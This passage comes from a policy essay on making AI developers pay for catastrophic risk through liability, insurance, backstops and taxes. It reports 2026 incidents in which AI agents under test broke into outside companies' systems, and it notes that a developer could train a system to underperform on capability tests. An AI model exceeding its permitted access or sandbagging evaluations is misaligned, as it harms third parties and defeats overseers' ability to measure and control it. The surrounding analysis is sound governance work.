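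American law also limits punitive damages. They normally require malice or recklessness, and Weil knows of no precedent for basing them on harm that never happened. The Supreme Court said in 2003 that few awards of more than nine times the compensation would satisfy constitutional due process. If the warning accident in the example did $100 million of harm, a $1.6 trillion award would be 16,000 times the compensation. An award of nine times the compensation would be $900 million, and a developer with a 1 percent chance of owing it would expect to pay $9 million towards a $16 billion risk.

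Weil cites some precedents for punitive awards at high multiples of compensatory damages and argues that courts or legislators could drop the requirement of malice. A statute can't override the due process limit on those multiples, but it might still help, because the Supreme Court compares punitive awards with the civil penalties that legislators have set for similar conduct. Unless courts relax the limit, it is a bigger obstacle to the proposal than any difficulty in estimating the risk.

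Proving causation can be hard when one company trains a model, another adapts it and a third sells it. Weil would let victims sue all three. Many American states apply "joint and several" liability, which lets a victim collect the whole award from any one defendant. That defendant can then seek contributions from the others. The rule protects victims when the seller is a small company with no money. The Future of Life Institute complains that large developers use contracts to push liability onto such companies, which can do little to test or fix the underlying model.

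Misuse by other people adds another step between the developer's actions and the harm. Weil thinks a court could plausibly hold Meta liable if it released a model that anyone could download and terrorists used a modified version to build a bioweapon. He is less confident about liability for theft by foreign governments, because a developer may be unable to prevent the theft even if it is liable. He suggests security rules and direct government help for that case.

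Open-weight models can also cause harms that liability can't cover. Suppose Chinese developers learn from Meta's model and catch up, OpenAI rushes out a system in response, and that system causes an accident. Weil accepts that no court would hold Meta liable, and says this may justify regulating open releases directly. Open weights also weaken his plan for warnings, because it assumes that developers will withdraw a system after it fails, and they can't recall a model that thousands of people have already copied.

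Weil's general reply to the objection that strict liability would hold back innovation is that it discourages only deployments whose risks exceed their benefits, and that governments should subsidize any benefits to outsiders separately. Geistfeld (2026), in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, argues that the usual case for strict liability neglects the cost of insuring it. *Rethinking Robot Liability* (2026) opposes strict liability for every AI harm, and Abraham and Sharkey (2026), in *Untangling AI Liability*, favour different legal doctrines for different harms. Weil's proposal mostly survives these criticisms because he confines strict liability to especially dangerous systems, so a customer service chatbot could stay under ordinary negligence.

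Liability is also hard to enforce across borders. Weil would like a treaty requiring countries, above all the United States and China, to enforce one another's judgments, but he doubts that it is feasible. He also concedes that private lawsuits would do little if governments took over the AI laboratories.

### American law in late 2026

Tort law in the United States is mostly state law, and someone harmed by an AI system usually has to prove negligence or a defective product. Treating AI development as abnormally dangerous would considerably extend existing doctrine. Product law imposes strict liability for defects, but plaintiffs first have to persuade a court that software is a product. One test is a suit against Elon Musk's xAI over sexualized images that its chatbot allegedly made of the plaintiff. Barnes & Thornburg's *How Will Courts Address Potential Liability Against AI Companies?*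 (2026) reports that her claims include defective design, failure to warn and negligence.

AI companies may also have less legal protection than social media companies had. Section 230, a federal law from 1996, largely shields websites from liability for what their users post. Moody's Analytics suggests, in a report that the Hindustan Times article cites, that the law may protect AI companies less because they help create the content.

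Several proposals in Congress would make lawsuits easier:

- The AI LEAD Act, introduced in September 2025, would apply product liability to AI. According to Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers*, a developer would be strictly liable for a defective system even if it had taken "all possible care", unless someone else had substantially modified the system.
- Senator Marsha Blackburn's draft of March 2026 would allow negligence, strict liability and warranty claims. Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes To AI Liability* (2026) adds that it would void contract terms that unreasonably limit liability and would repeal Section 230 after two years.
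- The AI Agent Accountability Act, from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy, deals with hacking. Developers would be liable if they had reason to know that an agent could hack and failed to add reasonable safeguards, as MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking* explains.

Senate negotiators have also discussed a "duty of care" that would require developers to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks. Reuters' *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks* says the measure would stop states from enforcing some of their own AI laws. Weil warns that judges sometimes read federal safety rules as replacing tort claims, and recommends a clause that expressly preserves those claims. President Trump suggested in September that he wouldn't sign new AI rules, according to Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring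 AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026).

The November elections, in which Democrats won both chambers, may change what Congress attempts. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that a business leaders' group has put AI liability rules on its list of requests. Any bill that the old Congress doesn't pass before it ends in January will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

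Proposals for state law differ on whether AI developers should be liable for catastrophes. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026), a model bill for state legislatures, would make developers of the most advanced models strictly liable. A bill in Illinois, the General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026), would instead protect them from civil liability for disasters that kill or seriously injure at least 100 people or do at least $1 billion of property damage. To be protected, developers would have to meet requirements for safety protocols and transparency reports, or qualify through European rules or a federal agreement. PPC Land reports that OpenAI backed the bill, but experts told Fortune (2026) in April that it was unlikely to pass.

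In the running example, neither state bill would change the developer's incentives by more than $100 million. Under the model bill, the developer would face $100 million of the $500 million expected loss, because it would still have only $1 trillion to lose. The Illinois shield would remove that $100 million if the developer qualified for it.

### European law in late 2026

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market from 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI systems, as a product, and makes manufacturers liable for defects without proof of negligence. The directive covers death, injury, property damage and the loss of data not used for work.

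Victims must still show that the product was defective and caused the harm, but the directive lets courts order the developer to disclose evidence. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court can also presume the defect, the causal link or both once the victim has shown that they are likely. A developer can generally escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. Strict liability should give developers an incentive to investigate unknown dangers, but this defence could remove much of that incentive for AI systems that fail in ways nobody understands.

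The directive excludes free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. It lets individuals, but not companies, claim compensation. It doesn't provide for punitive damages, so it has no equivalent of Weil's charge for near misses.

The European Commission proposed a companion law, the AI Liability Directive, in 2022. It would have helped victims who sued for negligence under national law by giving them access to evidence and, in some cases, a presumption that the developer's fault caused the harm. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and later did so. Companies harmed by AI systems therefore still depend on each member state's own laws, as the two Munich publishers did.

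### Who paid for the 2026 break-ins

When AI agents entered outside companies' systems during tests in 2026, the victims appear to have paid the initial costs themselves. National Law Review describes incidents involving several leading developers but mentions no payment to anyone harmed. *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident* (Krishnan, 2026), which covers a September hearing on the Hugging Face break-in, mentions none either. There may have been private settlements, but without a settlement or a court order, a company in Hugging Face's position pays for its own investigation and repairs.

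A lawsuit over that incident would avoid some of the usual obstacles. OpenAI has admitted that its models were responsible, and it could afford the damages. Hugging Face would probably still have to prove negligence, most likely by arguing that a reasonable developer would have contained the test better. OpenAI had told the models to attempt advanced attacks, so it could hardly claim not to have known they might be capable of hacking. Under the Hawley–Murphy bill, the dispute would be over whether OpenAI's safeguards were reasonable.

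Responsibility is less clear when several companies run a test together. National Law Review warns that the developer, the firm that evaluates the system and the customer that uses it may each blame the others. Contracts between them can settle who reimburses whom, but they don't bind outside victims, who never signed them.

Compensation alone would give a large developer little reason to change. Suppose a break-in cost its victim $20 million. Compensating the victim would cost a $1 trillion company 0.002 percent of its value, and even punitive damages of nine times that amount would bring the total to only $200 million. Under Weil's approach, a jury would estimate how much worse the same failure could have been. If it put the expected uncompensable harm at $16 billion, it would then have to decide whether to award that amount or that amount divided by the probability of the break-in.

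## Buying or requiring insurance

A court makes a developer pay after an accident, whereas an insurer collects its premium beforehand. If the insurer can see how careful each developer is, it can charge the careful ones less. In the running example, an insurer that covered the whole $5 trillion loss and charged exactly the expected loss would set a premium of $500 million, or half that if the developer tested. Testing would therefore save the developer $250 million in premiums, more than its $200 million cost.

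This works only if the insurer can check that the testing took place. If it can't, it has to charge the same premium either way, and a fully insured developer then has less reason to be careful than an uninsured one. Economists call this moral hazard. Insurers limit it by inspecting their customers, refusing claims from those who break the policy's terms, and making customers pay the first part of any loss. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* cites a study of American drivers who let their insurer monitor them in return for a possible discount. These drivers were already safer than average, and monitoring made them 30 percent safer still.

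### What makes a risk insurable

Suppose 100,000 households each insure a $300,000 house that has a 1 in 300 chance of burning down this year. The insurer expects about 333 fires and $100 million of claims, so it needs $1,000 from each household. If the fires are independent, a year with more than 400 should come only once in several thousand years. An extra $20 million in reserve is enough to pay every claim in almost any year. If investors want 5 percent a year for putting that money at risk, the reserve adds $10 to each household's bill.

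Insurers often judge a new risk by the nine criteria of the Berliner framework, including the size of the largest possible loss and of the average loss, whether losses happen at random, and whether the customer knows much more than the insurer. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* cites a 2025 finding that generative AI fails three of the nine and strains five more. The Geneva Association, a research body for the insurance industry, singles out very large maximum losses, large average losses and unequal information. Its survey suggests that the firms keenest to buy cover may be heavy users of AI and those that have already had serious incidents. If so, an insurer that charged every firm the average premium would attract the worst risks.

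Those problems concern businesses that use AI. A catastrophe caused by an advanced system would be much harder to insure because the possible loss is far larger, the developer holds most of the evidence, and there are no past catastrophes from which to estimate the odds.

Records of smaller AI incidents are growing, but they are a poor basis for setting premiums. Martin Eling, an insurance economist at the University of St. Gallen, examined four databases of AI incidents and lawsuits. According to Homeland Security Newswire's *Why AI Risks Are Harder to Insure Than Traditional Cyber Risks*, he estimated that cases grew 29.7 to 62.2 percent a year, depending on the database. He warns that the growth partly reflects wider use of AI and better reporting, so insurers shouldn't treat it as an estimate of losses.

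In one of the databases, physical harm was more than twice as common in systems without human oversight as in fully supervised ones. An insurer that based a discount for supervision on this comparison could overestimate how much supervision reduces harm, because the unsupervised systems may also be doing more dangerous work.

Past data can also go out of date quickly. Risk & Insurance's *Restricted AI Models and Opaque Benchmarks Threaten the Emerging AI Insurance Market* reports figures from Gallagher Re, a broker that arranges insurance for insurers. The average time attackers took to exploit a software flaw after its disclosure fell from more than two years in 2018 to about 10 hours in 2026. An insurer that still assumed its customers had months to repair a flaw would charge far too little.

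### Standing ready to pay $5 trillion

An insurer needs access to $5 trillion to be certain of paying a $5 trillion claim. If investors require a return of 5 percent a year for tying up and risking that money, the capital costs $250 billion a year. That is 500 times the expected loss of $500 million and 25 times the developer's profit. For the houses, the cost of capital was 1 percent of the expected loss.

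Diversification lowers the cost because the same money can back several policies that are unlikely to produce claims in the same year. The table shows the cost when several developers make independent deployments like the one in the example and share a single $5 trillion fund.

| Deployments sharing the fund | Capital cost for each | Premium for each | Chance of more than one catastrophe in a year |
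|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $250 billion | $250.5 billion | none |
| 10 | $25 billion | $25.5 billion | 1 in 2.2 million |
| 100 | $2.5 billion | $3 billion | 1 in 20,000 |
| 500 | $0.5 billion | $1 billion | 1 in 830 |

With 100 deployments, each developer could pay its premium and keep $7 billion of profit. But if all 100 shared a hidden flaw and failed together, the fund would owe $500 trillion, more than four times the world's yearly output, and could pay only 1% of it. Guaranteeing full payment would require 100 times as much capital, raising each premium back to $250.5 billion.

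AI losses could well be correlated, since many businesses rely on the same few models. *The coverage gap*, a newsletter article, cites Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon, who thinks insurers could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company. He worries, though, that a failure in a widely used model could produce thousands of claims at once.

Insurers could also use the same capital to back unrelated risks such as hurricanes and earthquakes, but they don't have enough of it. American property and casualty insurers have about $1.1 trillion of surplus to cover every kind of unexpected loss, according to *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* If they used all of it for this one policy, they could pay about a fifth of the loss. According to the article, a single company can buy at most about $20 billion of coverage, spread over several policies.

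Even if investors worldwide shared the risk, the premium would probably stay above $500 million, because they would lose their money when they needed it most. If a dollar were worth four times as much to them after the catastrophe, they would charge $2 billion.

An insurer could charge far less if it didn't hold enough money to pay the full claim. European rules require insurers to hold enough capital to survive all but the worst year in 200, and a 1 in 10,000 catastrophe is rarer than that. Suppose an insurer worth $50 billion sold the $5 trillion policy. It could lose no more than $50 billion, so at a 1 in 10,000 chance its expected loss would be $5 million, and it could make money by charging $10 million. The developer would have a certificate of insurance, but the victims would collect 1 percent of what the insurer had promised. A government that requires insurance therefore has to check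 that the insurer can pay.

### The market in late 2026

Most insurance for AI losses comes from policies that don't mention AI, which insurers call "silent" cover. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) estimates that more than 90 percent of insurers' exposure to AI is silent and largely unpriced, according to PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks* (2026). The figure comes from *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, a report that AIUC wrote with researchers from Anthropic, OpenAI and other organizations. A business with silent cover usually pays the same premium however carefully it uses AI, so the cover gives it no reason to be more careful.

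AIUC also estimates that an AI catastrophe could do about $100 billion of direct damage. The wider cost could reach trillions of dollars if insurers withdrew cover and businesses and investors lost confidence in AI. AIUC has an interest in these conclusions because it "certifies and insures AI agents" (Rosanes, *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply*). PYMNTS reports that some in the industry consider such warnings exaggerated and part of a campaign to sell new products. Aon gives the same 90 percent figure, but as a broker it also earns money when businesses buy more cover.

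Some insurers are removing AI from their ordinary policies. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy language for American insurers, introduced two optional exclusions for general liability policies. One removes generative AI from cover for both physical harm and "advertising injury", which includes defamation, while the other removes it only from cover for advertising injury. Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic's IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures* cites a count of 2,369 generative AI exclusions that insurers had filed with regulators in 49 states by mid-2026.

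A filing only gives an insurer the option to use an exclusion. AIG, one of the largest American insurers, told regulators that it had no immediate plans to use the one it had requested. Bloomberg Law reports that insurers have made limited use of such exclusions so far. The Hindustan Times reports that Marsh, the biggest insurance broker, told insurers that excluding AI would be a "backward step" and that it would advise clients to buy elsewhere.

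A business that loses cover through an exclusion bears the whole loss itself, up to what it owns, so it has more reason to be careful if it notices the change. But it also loses an outside party that might have inspected its systems. CSIS complains that insurers are "regulating by withdrawal" instead of setting standards that businesses must meet to get cover.

Other insurers sell policies specifically for AI, but with low limits. Munich Re offers up to $50 million against errors by AI models, which is 1/100,000 of the loss in the running example. Its subsidiary HSB covers small businesses for accidents such as water damage caused by a chatbot's bad installation instructions. QBE covers some fines under the European Union's AI Act, but only for customers that can show they comply with its governance rules, which gives them a reason to take precautions.

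According to Bloomberg Law, some insurance policies written for AI cover only a named model used for a declared purpose, and others exclude "black-box" systems that the customer can't explain. The black-box exclusion could leave out most advanced AI systems.

The largest developers want much more cover than they can get. In the Hindustan Times article, the head of Testudo, which insures AI, says these developers would buy billions of dollars of cover but that it "just doesn't exist on planet Earth". According to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic could use investor funds*, the Financial Times reported in 2025 that OpenAI had secured only about $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks and was considering setting aside investors' money for lawsuits. A developer that insures itself this way keeps its full incentive to avoid losses it can afford, but no insurer inspects its work.

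Anthropic filed for an initial public offering (IPO), its first sale of shares to the public, on 26 October 2026, according to IT Masters Mag's *IPO de Anthropic*. The company warned investors that a catastrophic incident might be more than any single insurer, and possibly the whole industry, had the capacity or expertise to cover. National Law Review adds that Anthropic may be unable to insure some AI liabilities at a reasonable price, or at all.

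Companies have a legal reason to list every danger in such a filing, so the warning alone is weak evidence. But it is consistent with what insurers say and with the size of insurers' capital. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* says the company could be worth more than $1 trillion after the sale, about as much as the developer in the running example.

Most of the evidence insurers have so far comes from smaller claims. RAND's *The Insurability of Artificial Intelligence* (September 2026) examined AI incidents, American lawsuits, state laws and insurers' filings. It found that misinformation was the most common kind of incident and that most lawsuits concerned intellectual property. Insurers can use such cases to price a policy that covers a chatbot defaming someone, but these cases are little help in estimating the odds of a $5 trillion disaster. RAND also identifies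 five ways AI could cause losses to accumulate across several kinds of insurance.

### When an insurer improves safety

Insurance that covers only a small part of a catastrophe's losses could still make the catastrophe less likely, if insurers were good at inspecting developers and setting standards. Cristian Trout examined that possibility in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (December 2025). He worked at AIUC by then, but according to a note in his *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (2026), he finished the research before he joined and AIUC did not pay for it.

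Trout argues that insurance reduces harm only if customers would take too little care without it, and if the insurer's efforts increase their care by more than the moral hazard of being insured reduces it.

Developers can't pay for the worst losses, so Trout expected the first condition to hold. He concluded, however, that insurance would do little to fix this problem at the largest companies. In the running example, adding $20 billion of cover to the developer's own $1 trillion raises its expected payments from $100 million to only $102 million. Testing would then save it $51 million instead of $50 million, which is still less than the $200 million that testing costs. Trout thinks the heads of OpenAI and xAI wouldn't behave much differently if each company had to keep $20 billion in cash for accidents.

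He sees more promise in correcting other causes of carelessness:

- **The race for customers.** An insurer that covers several developers doesn't care which of them launches first, so it has less reason than they do to cut corners on safety.
- **Overconfidence.** The developer willing to build a dangerous system fastest is often the one that most underestimates the danger. Insurers have long experience of rare disasters and usually charge more when they are unsure of the odds.
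- **Shared reputation.** A disaster at one developer could turn customers and governments against all of them, but each has an incentive to let the others pay for caution.
- **Safety research.** An insurer that covered the whole industry would gain from discoveries that no single developer could profit from.

Trout expects insurers to help most with catastrophes that hurt third parties. The risk of losing customers already does much to prevent everyday product failures.

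His second condition is harder to meet. American car insurers jointly fund an institute that crash-tests cars and publishes safety ratings, but Trout calls such cooperation the exception. In the running example, a $20 billion policy has an expected claim of $2 million, so the $200 million round of testing would save the insurer only $1 million. If the insurer demanded the testing, the developer could switch to another insurer that didn't.

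Trout therefore recommends a law that requires frontier developers to insure against catastrophes and encourages them all to use one specialized insurer. A developer with no other insurer to turn to would have to accept that insurer's conditions or cancel the deployment and lose its $10 billion profit. The law would not require coverage for routine accidents. It would ban pure captives, which are insurers owned by the company they insure, because a developer that used one would be inspecting itself.

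Under such a law, the insurer's approval is in effect a licence to deploy, and the insurer has more power through its ability to refuse cover than through the premium it charges. But an ordinary insurer with only $1 million at stake has little reason to use that power well. It might demand too little testing, or so much that it blocks useful systems.

Trout prefers a mutual, an insurer that its customers own. Suppose five developers like the one in the example each plan a similar deployment, and a catastrophe at any one of them would also cut the value of the other four by a fifth. A rule that made all five test would save each developer $50 million from its own lower risk and $40 million from the lower risk at the others. They would therefore agree to testing that cost each of them up to $90 million. They would agree to the $200 million testing only if a catastrophe at one developer cut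 the value of each of the others by at least three-quarters. A mutual can make developers more careful, but it leaves out most of the harm to everyone else.

Trout cites research on environmental harm, including a study of oil and gas drilling, which finds that requiring insurance can improve results. This may not hold for AI, because an insurer can cover much more of the damage from a leaking well than from a global catastrophe.

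He also accepts that insurers handle known uncertainties better than dangers nobody has thought of, although he doubts that other institutions do better. The required level of cover needs to be set carefully. If the law demanded the full $5 trillion, nobody could buy it, and the mandate would amount to a ban.

### Nuclear power

The United States already requires insurance against one kind of technological catastrophe. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 divides the liability for a reactor accident into layers:

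1. The operator of each large plant buys $500 million of private cover from American Nuclear Insurers, a pool of insurance companies.
2. If the damage is greater, every operator in the country pays an equal share for each of its reactors, up to about $166 million per reactor. With about 95 reactors, this layer comes to nearly $16 billion.
3. The industry's liability stops there, and Congress decides how to compensate the remaining victims.

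The first two layers together would cover about 0.3 percent of a $5 trillion loss. The first gives operators a reason to improve safety, because American Nuclear Insurers inspects plants and adjusts each premium to an engineering rating. In the second, a careful operator owes as much as a careless one.

The second layer, which Congress added in 1975, should at least give operators a reason to watch one another, because an accident at any plant costs them all money. But according to Trout, they didn't create an effective mutual or police themselves until after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, when they began to pay premiums in advance. The possibility of a future bill seems to have had less effect than the accident. The plant's operator also had liability insurance from American Nuclear Insurers when the accident happened, although nobody knows how many accidents there would have been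 without it.

After the Three Mile Island accident, nuclear plant operators set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which inspects plants and grades them. They also set up a mutual insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), which accepts only INPO members and uses the inspections to set premiums. Trout considers this arrangement an unusually successful case of an industry regulating itself, and a model for AI developers.

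Government power has been an important part of that success. INPO once forced out a plant owner's top executives by passing damaging information to the federal regulator, which can revoke a plant's licence. Federal rules also became stricter after the accident, so the improvement in safety can't all be due to the mutual.

AI developers also have less of their own property at stake than nuclear plant owners do. NEIL mainly covers damage to its members' plants and the cost of shutdowns. A reactor accident can destroy a plant worth billions of dollars, so the members' interest in preventing one is close to the public's. An AI catastrophe could leave the developer's data centres undamaged while other people bore most of the loss.

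Critics regard the limit on liability as a subsidy, because operators pay nothing for damage above it. Defenders reply that such accidents are extremely rare, and that private insurers wouldn't have entered the market without help from the government. The size of the subsidy depends mainly on how likely such an accident is assumed to be. If an accident would do $100 billion of damage above the limit, the free cover is worth $100,000 per reactor each year when the annual chance of an accident at each reactor is one in a million, and $10 million when it is one in 10,000.

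Published estimates vary almost as much. In 1990 the economists Jeffrey Dubin and Geoffrey Rothwell put the subsidy at about $22 million per reactor per year. Other economists later corrected their method and got about $2.3 million, and in 2008 the Congressional Budget Office estimated $600,000. A limit on AI developers' liability would be even harder to value, because AI lacks the decades of operating records that reactors have.

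### Cyber insurance

Insurance against hacking and data breaches started much like today's insurance market for AI. Ordinary policies covered some of these losses without mentioning them, insurers responded by adding exclusions, and a separate market then developed. Insurers had a strong reason to improve their customers' security, but researchers disagree about how much they improved it.

There is some evidence that cyber insurers have helped companies improve their security. They often offer security advice, and after ransomware claims rose sharply around 2020, many refused to cover companies that didn't require a second proof of identity at login. But companies that buy insurance and accept such conditions may already be more careful than others, so comparing them with uninsured companies can make insurers look more effective than they are.

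Trout cites several studies that are more critical. Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff found that cyber insurers hire lawyers who keep damaging information about a breach hidden. This can reduce what a company pays in court but make it harder for anyone to learn from the attack. Shauhin Talesh and Bryan Cunningham found that insurers used new data and technology to sell and price policies, but that this had a minimal and "largely symbolic" effect on insurers' own behaviour.

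This is a serious problem for AI, because a liability insurer saves money whether it prevents the harm or only keeps the victim from winning in court. A developer's insurer might advise it not to keep written records of near misses, even though other developers and regulators would want to see them. Trout recommends clear and strict liability, which leaves less to argue about in court and makes preventing accidents the better way to reduce claims. Compulsory incident reporting would also help, because developers couldn't use secrecy to protect themselves.

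### Pools, catastrophe bonds and backstops

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* predicts that insurers could offer AI policies with limits in the billions of dollars by 2030 if the industry cooperates. For the largest disasters, it suggests a mutual insurer formed by frontier developers, catastrophe bonds, government backstops and special liability rules. All of these could provide more money for victims, but some would weaken the incentive to take care.

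A pool spreads a loss among its members, and its effect on how careful they are depends on how it divides the payment. If five developers agreed to split a $1 trillion payment equally, whoever caused the catastrophe, the developer that caused it would pay $200 billion instead of $1 trillion. The testing would then save that developer $10 million instead of $50 million. If the pool charged each member according to its own risk, the saving would return to $50 million.

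Catastrophe bonds raise the money from investors, who earn a high rate of interest while a trustee keeps their money in safe assets. If the disaster named in the bond happens, the investors lose some or all of what they invested, and that money goes towards the claims. Because investors pay in advance, the victims don't depend on an insurer staying solvent.

The market for catastrophe bonds passed $50 billion only in 2025, and that amount is 1 percent of the loss in the running example. Hurricane bonds can pay out when the wind reaches a stated speed, but AI disasters have no equally simple measure. According to AI Frontiers' *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, some writers favour catastrophe bonds for AI risk, but investors would probably need data on past losses, which is very hard to find.

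A bond's interest rate could reward care, because investors would accept a lower rate from a developer that had tested its system. But the terms often stay fixed for about three years, so a developer that became careless after selling a bond would pay no more until it needed to sell another. If the bond paid claims that the developer would otherwise have paid, the developer would also have less to lose from an accident.

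A government backstop can pay far more than pools or bonds, but a free one gives developers no reason to be careful. It can even make them less careful if they expect a rescue, which Trout calls "charity hazard". The United States backs up insurers against terrorism losses, charging nothing in advance and recovering some of the cost afterwards at a flat rate. Trout cites evidence that this scheme made insurers less careful than similar schemes in other rich countries did. But he also credits the terrorism and nuclear backstops with leading private companies to provide more insurance.

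The table applies several arrangements to the running example under strict liability. It leaves out insurers' capital costs and profits.

| Arrangement | Developer's expected cost without testing | Saving from the $200 million of testing |
|---|---|---|
| No insurance | $100 million | $50 million |
| $20 billion of cover on top of its own assets, priced by risk | $102 million | $51 million |
| Five developers split a $1 trillion payment equally | $100 million | $10 million |
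| Free backstop, with liability limited to $20 billion | $2 million | $1 million |
| Backstop for the other $4 trillion, for a flat fee of $400 million | $500 million | $50 million |
| Backstop for the other $4 trillion, priced by risk | $500 million | $250 million |

An AI version of the Price-Anderson Act would resemble the fourth row if it capped liability at the amount insurers could cover. Some industry officials have already asked the American government for a liability backstop, according to the Hindustan Times article. Victims might be more certain of payment, but the developer would lose almost all of its financial reason to test. A government that offers a backstop should therefore leave the developer liable up to its full $1 trillion and charge it for the rest.

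Testing pays for itself only in the last row. That arrangement requires the government to estimate each developer's risk and lower the fee when the developer becomes safer. Governments have found this difficult even with floods, for which they have long records. The American flood insurance programme has had persistent trouble with its prices and finances. A risk-based fee for a backstop resembles a tax, and so does "apocalypse insurance", a proposed premium for extinction risk on which nobody could ever claim.

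## Designing taxes, permits and deposits

A government can collect a tax before deployment, so it doesn't matter whether the developer could pay after a disaster or whether anyone would be left to sue. The difficulty is choosing what to tax. Many designs borrow from carbon pricing, in which companies pay for each tonne of greenhouse gas they emit. AI risk resembles carbon emissions in that the harm crosses borders, but it lacks most of the features that make carbon practical to tax.

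### Carbon as a model

Officials can measure carbon emissions in tons. Bornstein and Bedi (2026), in *AI Cap-and-Trade*, estimate that OpenAI uses about 850,000 kilowatt-hours of electricity a day to answer users' prompts. American power stations emit about 0.81 pounds of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour, so those answers cause about 350 tons of emissions a day. Nobody has a similar way to convert a day of AI use into a probability of catastrophe.

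The harm from carbon also grows roughly in proportion to emissions, so every tonne can have the same price. With AI, most of the new danger may come from the first developer to build a more capable kind of system. A rival that builds a similar one a year later may add much less.

Suppose the first developer expects a profit of $10 billion and adds a 1 in 1,000,000 chance of extinction, an expected loss of $16 billion. Four followers each expect a profit of $2 billion and add a tenth as much risk, an expected loss of $1.6 billion. If the government divided the total expected loss of $22.4 billion equally, each of the five would owe $4.48 billion. The first developer would still deploy, even though its system's expected harm exceeds its profit. The charge would also deter the followers, whose profits exceed the harm they are expected to do.

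Charging the first developer more would correct this and make winning a race less attractive. But a fixed fee for being first would encourage developers to wait for a rival to pay it and then overtake that rival by a small step. The charge would therefore have to rise with the size of each advance, which requires a measure of capability.

Carbon taxes make sense when there are millions of emitters, because no official could work out the cheapest way for each to cut emissions. Only a few companies build the most advanced AI, so a regulator could inspect each one. But a small group of rich companies can also lobby effectively. Faivre and Cen (2026) warn in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* that such companies have the means and motive to narrow a tax, while the people it should protect are scattered.

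As with carbon, a government acting alone may charge too little. If the United States counted only the risk to its own residents, about 340 million people, at its official $14.2 million per statistical life, it would price the 1 in 1,000,000 chance of extinction at about $4.8 billion. The $10 billion deployment would go ahead, even though the expected loss to the whole world is larger than the profit.

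### What a government could tax

In a July 2026 paper, Faivre and Cen recommend taxing something that officials can verify and the taxpayer can reduce. If the aim is to change behaviour, the tax should fall close to the harmful activity. For harms that are hard to reverse, that usually means taxing development rather than use.

| Tax base | What it tracks | How developers could avoid it | Who could verify it |
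|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Size of the training run, and roughly its capability | Better algorithms, training abroad, more computing after training | Cloud providers, a chip registry |
| Training data | Amount of material used | Smaller but better datasets, repeated use of the same data | Auditors with access to training records |
| Measured capability | Dangerous skills | Training a system to do badly on the test, or to stop just below a threshold | Independent evaluators with access to the system |
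| Deployment | Amount of use | Internal use, releasing the weights for others to run | Tax officials, from billing records |
| Revenue | Commercial success | Moving sales or profits to another company or country | Tax officials |

Training compute, the number of computer operations used to train a system, is easier to verify than most of the others because a large run needs many specialized chips. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) lists several ways to track it, including required reports from cloud providers and developers, an international chip registry, and workload monitoring that protects private information.

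Bornstein and Bedi report that the largest training runs are approaching 10²⁷ operations. If the system in the running example came from a run of that size, a $16.5 billion tax would equal $16.50 per billion billion operations. The government would have to limit that rate to training. They estimate that an ordinary prompt takes about 800 trillion operations, so at the same rate the tax on each prompt would be 1.3 cents. A service that answered 2.5 billion prompts a day would owe about $12 billion a year for work that might add almost no risk of catastrophe. But exempting use would leave a gap in the tax, because some systems become more capable when they compute for longer on each answer.

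Like any flat fee, a tax on compute alone gives developers no reason to test. Faivre and Cen suggest tax credits for companies that meet safety benchmarks. In the running example, the tax could start at $16.5 billion and fall to $8.25 billion once an independent inspector confirmed the $200 million of testing. Faivre and Cen caution that a company might pass a formal test without making its system much safer.

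A data tax can separate general systems from narrow ones if it is also based on parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. Suppose the tax is proportional to the number of parameters times the bytes of training data, and a language model with 175 billion parameters and 45 terabytes of text owes $1 billion. A skin cancer detector with 800,000 parameters and 7.2 gigabytes of images would then owe 73 cents. But a terabyte of recipes would add as much to a model's tax as a terabyte of virology papers, unless officials set a different rate for each kind of data.

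Measured capability is the tax base closest to the danger. For instance, an evaluator can test whether a system can break into a computer network. But taxing capability would give developers a reason to want low scores, and it would discourage skills that help defenders as well as attackers.

*Can Tax Policy Help Us Control Artificial Intelligence?* (Avi-Yonah, 2025) proposes taxing measured harm. Officials would score each AI program on indices of problems such as false statements and copyright infringement, and its income tax would depend on the scores. Countries would collect the tax based on where users live, because users are harder to move than servers. This could work for harms that happen often enough to count, but a program that poses a catastrophic risk could score well until the catastrophe happens.

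Avi-Yonah would also push owners to put each program in its own company by making them fully liable if they didn't. A separate company is easier to tax but, like any thinly funded subsidiary, harder to collect from after a large loss.

Taxes on deployment are usually charged per token, the pieces of text that a language model reads and writes. Faivre and Cen point out that a token tax would not cover most of the work of building a new model. It would also not have covered the attack on Hugging Face, which happened during a test. A tax per request, rather than per token, would favour one long request to a powerful model over several short requests to weaker ones.

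Revenue is easy to measure but is a poor measure of danger. For the risks of very large models, Faivre and Cen consider a tax on unusually high profits, though they acknowledge that it wouldn't price any particular harm. If the government took half of any profit above $2 billion, the developer in the running example would pay $4 billion and still deploy. If the developer could deduct the cost of testing, the government would in effect pay half of it, but the developer would still spend $100 million to save only $50 million in expected liability.

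### Keeping up with better algorithms

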